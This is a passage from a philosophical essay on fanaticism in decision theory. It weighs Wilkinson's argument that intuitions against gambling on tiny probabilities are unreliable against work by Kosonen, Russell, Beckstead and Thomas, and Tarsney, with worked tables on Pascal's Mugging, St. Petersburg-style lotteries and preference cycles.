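| 10^4 (one person's lifetime) | 1 in 10^6 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10^4 | 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 10^14 |
| 10^14 (10 billion such people) | 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 in 10^18 | about 63 in 100 |
| 10^14 | 1 in 10^100 | about 1 in 10^86 |

If everyone now alive spent a lifetime taking gambles with a 1 in 10^18 chance of success, they would still almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson therefore needs far more agents, and in a footnote he says the world plausibly contains infinitely many. With infinitely many independent attempts, success somewhere is practically guaranteed, however small the chance of each.

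But the attempts have to be independent, and in Dyson's Wager they are not. The research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, which it probably lacks. If the structure is wrong, the research fails for every donor in the universe, and adding more donors only adds more deaths from malaria. The appeal to distant agents is also awkward for Wilkinson because one of his arguments for fanaticism relies on the idea that remote, unaffected events should not change which option is better.

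Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, illustrates the same problem with a story. Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years. Heads brings an astronomical number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. Because they maximise expected utility, people accept every time, although the coin will almost certainly never land heads in 20 million flips. Satan then makes the offer on other planets, whose inhabitants also accept. The chance of heads ever coming up anywhere is one in a googolplex, or 1 in 10^(10^100), so the universe will almost certainly be without joy. Kosonen concludes that if agents should follow the policy that is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, they should not maximise expected utility in this case, even as a group.

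### Which chances may an agent ignore?

Nicholas Smith argues from the limits of human calculation. Any sensible theory lets people ignore outcomes with probability zero. But people have limited time and computing power and cannot work out probabilities with perfect precision, so Smith thinks a practical rule must tolerate a small margin of error. People may therefore also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small number ε. Smith concludes only that they are *permitted* to do this. He also seems to prefer a version that is compatible with fanaticism, in which ε varies with the lottery and, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, always stays below the probability of the least likely one.

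Wilkinson uses a regress to argue against a fixed threshold ε. If every rule must tolerate some imprecision, so must the rule that people may ignore chances below ε. They may then ignore chances below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually chances of any size. This is a good objection to requiring tolerance of every rule. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that people should not have to act on distinctions they cannot draw, such as that between 1 in 10^18 and 1 in 10^19. Wilkinson can hardly deny that people are bad at such distinctions, since his debunking argument relies on how badly they handle small probabilities.

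Anyone who recommends ignoring small chances must say which ones. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because, as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* explains, this was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. A threshold based on everyday habits is very vulnerable to Wilkinson's argument. Someone who faced that risk every day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, would have a 63 per cent chance of dying.

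Kosonen's thesis contains the most detailed search for a better rule. The simplest version ignores any outcome whose probability is below the threshold, but describing outcomes finely enough puts every one of them below it. Other versions use improbable outcomes only to break ties, ignore improbable states of the world, or ignore only the very best and very worst results. Kosonen finds advantages in discounting small probabilities, and she uses this discounting to resist an argument in population ethics for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

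She also presses a serious objection to discounting, which is that people who do it are vulnerable to money pumps, or sequences of trades that leave them worse off for certain. Barrett illustrates the problem with two boxes:

| | 5% chance | 5% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| **Safe box** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Someone who ignores chances of 5 per cent or less values the risky box at $20 and the safe box at $109, so they will pay for the safe box even when they could have the risky one for free. They then learn whether the boxes are in the 90 per cent column. If so, the risky box contains $20 and the safe box $10. If not, the risky box has a 50 per cent chance of containing $1,000,000, which is far too likely for them to ignore. Either way, they will pay again to switch to the risky box. This problem, like the one with the St. Petersburg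 coin trades, doesn't come from misjudging probabilities. Barrett thinks the fanatic's position is worse, because the fanatic's losses have no upper limit.

Kosonen therefore does not simply reject fanaticism. According to a forum *Summary* of her work on the far future, she also thinks that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. She does not discuss the debunking argument in her thesis's survey of the arguments for and against fanaticism or in her later essay. In both, she treats the counterintuitiveness of the fanatical verdict as a drawback, compares it with the drawbacks of the alternatives, and calls the debate inconclusive.

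### Planning for one's own mistakes

If people judge small probabilities badly, they have reason to distrust their estimate of ε as well as their feelings about it. Their best policy might then be to refuse long shots, even if fanaticism is true. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, explores this idea in a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. A mugger offered Pascal 10^18 days of happy life for his wallet, which Pascal valued as much as one such day. Pascal put the chance that the mugger was honest at 1 in 10^16, so the offer was worth 100 days in expectation, and he handed over the wallet. Arnauld warns him that there are more muggers around and asks him to plan for the possibility that he will misjudge their honesty.

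In a simple first model, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, and Pascal's estimate of which chance he faces is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he estimates, the true chance is on average about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then offers just enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days.

| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | True expected value in days | Best plan |
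|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 | Accept |

Pascal's best plan is therefore to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest, because he has probably overestimated them, and to accept offers from those who seem exceptionally dishonest, because he has probably underestimated them. Pascal finds this bizarre, and Arnauld agrees that it seems so.

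Arnauld then tries a more realistic model, in which Pascal's errors are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Such errors inflate expected values, since the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is well above the middle one. If the true chance is centred on 10^−16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three, Arnauld says that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seemed to return a hundred times the wallet's value.

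That figure does not follow from the model. If Pascal estimates the chance at 10^−12, the middle of the range for the true chance is about 10^−14.8. But expected value depends on the average, which the upper end of the range pulls up to about 2.6 × 10^−12, for the same reason that Arnauld gives for distrusting the estimate. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate slightly and accept. Cutting the estimate by a factor of about 225 is right only when it is near 1 in 100 million. The model supports refusal less often than Arnauld says, and even on his figures Pascal should accept a large enough offer.

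Wilkinson's evidence of unreliability therefore supports anti-fanatical conduct only to the extent of being wary of long shots that look surprisingly promising. The dialogue cannot count against fanaticism itself, because Arnauld and Pascal assume throughout that Pascal should maximise expected utility without any upper limit. In Dyson's Wager the donor knows the probability, so there is no estimate to correct. Real donors have to estimate it, and they should plan to scale their estimates down if they tend to exaggerate small chances, or up if they tend to dismiss them.

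## Whether the same doubt reaches the arguments for fanaticism

If people are bad judges of small chances, fanatics presumably are too. Wilkinson gives four arguments for fanaticism, and in each he argues that rejecting it has a consequence he finds implausible or absurd. A critic can therefore object that the debunking argument would also discredit some of the judgements behind Wilkinson's own case. How serious this objection is depends on what those judgements are about.

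### The continuum argument

The first argument, from Beckstead, starts with a lottery that saves one life for certain. The next lottery saves 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999, and the one after that saves 10^(10^10) lives with a probability of 0.999999^2. Each further lottery cuts the chance of success by one part in a million and vastly raises the number of lives it would save. Each step looks like an improvement. If betterness is transitive, the last lottery is better than the first, however long the sequence is.

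| Steps taken | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 |
| 4.6 million | 1 in 100 |
| 16.1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 41.4 million | 1 in 10^18 |
| 230 million | 1 in 10^100 |

Wilkinson calls the principle behind the steps Minimal Trade-Offs. Under this principle, there is some number *r* below 1 such that, for any value *v* and any probability *p*, a large enough multiple of *v* with probability *r* × *p* is better than *v* with probability *p*. The same *r* has to work for every *p*, because if the cuts could shrink as the probability fell, the sequence might level off before it reached the tiny probabilities that fanaticism is about.

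So the principle must hold for chances as small as 1 in 10^18 as well as for near certainties. About eight-ninths of the 41.4 million steps come after the chance has dropped below 1 per cent, where Wilkinson tells readers to give their intuitions little weight.

A defender of Minimal Trade-Offs can reply that ignoring small chances would not produce the intuition behind it. Someone who treats both 10^−18 and 0.999999 × 10^−18 as zero would think both lotteries worthless and be indifferent between them. People who find the principle plausible think the second lottery is better, so they cannot be treating both chances as zero. This is a good reply on the specific reading of the debunking argument, which attributes the anti-fanatical intuition to rounding ε down to zero. It doesn't help on the general reading, which discounts intuitions about small chances whether they support fanaticism or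 oppose it.

The reply also doesn't account for another kind of neglect. Tarsney distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability, and a person can ignore the differences while taking the probabilities seriously. Someone who ignores the lost millionth at each step sees a much bigger prize with no drop in probability, and will accept every trade. This resembles the everyday mistake about seat belts.

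A fanatic can avoid this explanation only by claiming that the bigger prize outweighs the lost chance, not just that the loss is too small to notice. That is easy to believe at the first step, where ten billion lives replace one. It is harder to check at later steps, because nobody has a feeling for how much better the next prize is. The judgement there relies on the assumption that value keeps growing without limit.

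Which step of the sequence an anti-fanatic rejects depends on their theory. Someone who discounts chances below 1 in 10^18 rejects a step after about 41 million steps. The earlier bounded utility function, with its ceiling of 1,000, implies rejecting the second step. Saving 10^10 lives has a utility of 999.9999, so the lottery after one step has an expected utility of 999.9989. The next lottery is worse however many lives it could save, because its expected utility cannot exceed 0.999999^2 × 1,000, or about 999.998. Success is almost certain in both lotteries, so evidence that people dismiss small chances of success gives no reason to doubt this ranking. Scope insensitivity might give one, since the ranking depends on how little utility the extra lives add.

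Wilkinson doesn't put much weight on this argument. He allows that a reader may find the falsity of Minimal Trade-Offs more plausible than the truth of fanaticism, and he sees no obvious problem with denying the principle apart from the clash with intuition. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present the same conflict as a trilemma in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. One must accept fanaticism (which they call recklessness), refuse some trade of this kind (timidity), or deny that betterness is transitive.

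### Scale Independence and ancient history

Wilkinson's second argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when every outcome in both is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, he compares a certain value of 1 with a 90 per cent chance of 2, and thinks that doubling the values should not change which lottery is better.

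This intuition has nothing to do with small probabilities, but the principle also applies to vast values, where bounded utility violates it. The bounded function favours a 1-in-100 chance of saving 2,000 lives over saving one life for certain. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, the function favours the sure rescue instead, because saving 1,000 lives for certain has a utility of 500, while a 1-in-100 chance of saving 2 million has an expected utility of just under 10.

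Wilkinson supports the principle with an argument as well as an intuition. Totalists measure value in an arbitrary unit, so a ranking of lotteries that changes with the scale must depend on something their theory of value doesn't supply. A reader can accept this argument without trusting any feeling about vast numbers, though a defender of bounded utility will reply that the ranking may depend on more than totalism supplies.

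An anti-fanatic who keeps Scale Independence must instead accept that there are two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds this sensitivity to probability absurd. But if the two probabilities are near 1 in 10^18, his reaction is a judgement about two tiny chances and a vast prize, and the debunking argument threatens it as much as it threatens Minimal Trade-Offs. He also admits that fanatics accept something similar at zero, where raising a chance from zero to a tiny ε can greatly change the value of a lottery. He answers that zero differs in kind from any positive chance, whereas two positive chances differ only in degree.

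The last two arguments begin from intuitions that concern neither small probabilities nor vast values. The Egyptology Objection begins from the intuition that a choice today should not depend on what happened in ancient Egypt if the choice cannot affect it. A totalist donor who is unsure how much value ancient Egypt contained must add that uncertain value, B, to the value of each option. For some distributions of B, Stochastic Dominance implies that the risky lottery plus B is better than the safe lottery plus B, even if the risky lottery is no better by itself. The donor's choice of charity would then depend on their uncertainty about Egypt.

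The Indology Objection moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. It also uses Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome doesn't change the ranking. An anti-fanatic would have to prefer the gamble now while knowing that any discovery about the Indus Valley would remove that preference. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to wait for years of research when every possible result supports the same verdict.

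Wilkinson reintroduces vast values when he constructs B. For a sure value of 1 and a risky chance of 1 in 10^18, his distribution must be wide enough to leave an even chance that the background value is more than 10^18 lives away from its central estimate. Ancient Egypt could hardly have contained that much value, and Wilkinson grants that a donor may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem. Still, the intuitions themselves are about irrelevant facts and foreseeable changes of mind. He considers each of his arguments more compelling than the one before, so the objection that they prove too much most weakens the argument he trusts least.

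### Russell's coin lotteries

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell challenges the stronger arguments without relying on psychology. He starts with Separability, the general principle behind the idea that distant events are irrelevant. Under Separability, one lottery is better than another exactly when it remains better when the same background lottery is added to both. Beckstead and Thomas's version of the argument from distant events can be based on this principle. Russell shows that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

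Lottery W is the St. Petersburg coin, which creates 2^*n* lives if the first heads comes on flip *n*. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome, so each offers a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. By Stochastic Dominance, W is better than each of them.

Russell then uses a "bonus" coin to arrange the outcomes of X and Y. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

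| First heads | W | X and Y if bonus coin is heads | X and Y if bonus coin is tails | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip 2 | 4 | 1 and 7 | 7 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip 3 | 8 | 1 and 15 | 15 and 1 | 16 | 16 |

X still has the right probabilities. It creates one life when the bonus coin lands heads, which is half the time, and three lives when the bonus coin lands tails and flip 1 lands heads, which is a quarter of the time.

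Suppose one lottery takes place on Earth and another in a distant galaxy. Since W is better than X, Separability implies that W + W is better than X + W. Since W is also better than Y, it implies that X + W is better than X + Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the last two columns show that W + W and X + Y create the same number of lives however the coins land. One of the principles must be false, and Russell keeps Stochastic Dominance. He concludes that intuitions about separability, though strong, "are not to be trusted".

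Russell raises a similar problem for the Indology Objection, which he bases on a principle called Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one lottery is not better than another given any possible answer to some question, then it is not better before anyone knows the answer. Russell proves that Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

A fanatic must consider some lotteries better than any prize they can yield, which is the feature of the St. Petersburg coin that troubled Barrett. The proof uses two such lotteries that depend on separate coins, with every prize slightly larger in the second. The second is therefore better by Stochastic Dominance. But once someone learns how the second coin landed, the second lottery is worth only some finite prize, and the unresolved first lottery is better than that. The second lottery is then not better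 whatever the result, so by Negative Reflection it was not better beforehand, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance.

The premises of the Indology Objection therefore cannot all be true. The result also means that Wilkinson's complaint applies to fanatics, who must sometimes have preferences that they know any further information would remove. Barrett likewise argues that fanatics face some of the same difficulties they raise for moderates.

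Russell's results amount to a debunking by inconsistency, this time of an intuition that supports fanaticism. But if Separability is restricted to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and, given modest assumptions about value, supports fanaticism again. Russell asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle when the reason for it, that distant events are irrelevant, would equally support the unrestricted one. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

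### Wilkinson's narrower principle

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that an argument based on full Separability fails. He replaces Separability with a principle that applies only when the background is probabilistically independent of both options, so that learning how one turned out would reveal nothing about the other. This restriction blocks Russell's contradiction, since W, X and Y all depend on the same coin flips. It still permits an Egyptology argument, because a donor's choice of charity is normally uncorrelated with what happened in ancient Egypt.

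He still has to explain why someone should accept the narrower principle but not the general one, and he rejects two possible explanations. The first is that correlated backgrounds change how risky an option is. This fails because the narrower principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caring about risk. The second is the Sure Thing Principle, on which an option is better if it would be at least as good given every answer to some question and better given at least one. The form he needs covers questions with infinitely many answers, and it conflicts with fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance in much the same way as Negative Reflection does.

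His preferred defence is a weaker rule, the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies only when each answer leaves the agent with the same pair of options, apart from a fixed amount added to every outcome. If the first option is better in every such pair, it is better overall. When the background is independent, the donor is in this situation, because each possible history of Egypt adds the same constant to both options. The rule does not apply to Russell's two independent coins, where different answers leave different comparisons.

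This repair is reasonable and doesn't depend on intuitions about tiny chances, but the principle it supports is very strong. In the original paper, Wilkinson aimed to defend fanaticism from premises weaker than expected value theory, so that people who reject the theory would still have to take his argument seriously. Readers who reject the theory because they think some risk aversion is reasonable have much the same reason to reject the new principle. Defenders of bounded utility will also deny that adding a constant to every outcome is always harmless, because on their view a further life adds less value when the world already contains a great deal of it.

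Wilkinson also argues that a theory should respect the intuition about Egypt in as many cases as it can without giving up Stochastic Dominance or transitivity. An anti-fanatic can likewise keep as much of the intuition about long shots as consistency allows.

### Tarsney's three principles

Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuition against fanaticism covers more than choices between a certainty and a long shot. A voter slightly changes a candidate's existing chance of winning, and a donor who works to prevent human extinction slightly changes a risk that is already substantial. People who dislike fanaticism will probably also object to giving up a solid benefit for such a small change in the odds.

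He therefore considers a general form of anti-fanaticism. It requires that, for some improvement and some small probability, a person always prefers to make every possible outcome better by that improvement than to move that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This must hold however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney proves that the general view conflicts with three principles:

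- **Acyclicity:** if a person prefers each option in a sequence to the one before it, they do not prefer the first to the last.
- **Minimal Dominance:** if one outcome is better than another, a person should prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- **No best or worst outcome:** any outcome could be at least a little better or a little worse.

To illustrate the proof, suppose there are four equally likely states and the anti-fanatic's small probability is 1 in 4, which is unrealistically high but keeps the table short. The numbers in the table are counts of improvements, such as extra years of happy life.

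| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each row adds one improvement in every state and then takes five away in a single state. A general anti-fanatic must prefer each row to the one above, because a sure improvement outweighs a 1-in-4 chance of a large loss. By the end, they have exchanged a guaranteed 5 for a guaranteed 4. Minimal Dominance requires them to prefer A to E, which completes a cycle. With a threshold of 1 in 10^18, the cycle would take 10^18 steps. Tarsney thinks this length makes the cycle somewhat easier to accept, but he still considers giving up Acyclicity a very serious drawback.

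This argument does not rely on psychology, since even someone who had no biases and understood every probability perfectly could not consistently accept general anti-fanaticism and all three principles. If the principles are true, general anti-fanaticism is false, whereas Wilkinson's debunking argument could show only that the intuition against fanaticism deserves little weight.

But Tarsney's target is broader than the view Wilkinson attacks. A person with an increasing but bounded utility function can satisfy all three principles and still reject fanaticism as Wilkinson defines it, so Tarsney's proof does not refute their view. They must still accept some trades that look fanatical, such as giving up a sure benefit for a very slight increase in an already high chance of an excellent future.

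The anti-fanatical intuition is therefore in much the same position as the intuition about separability. Each conflicts with very plausible principles when applied to every case, and each has a restricted version that avoids the conflict. If Russell is right that an intuition's failure as a general principle should reduce confidence in its particular cases, the refusal to gamble in Dyson's Wager loses some support too. Tarsney recommends a middle position that lets people have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure goods. He does not infer that fanaticism is true. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the similar view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.
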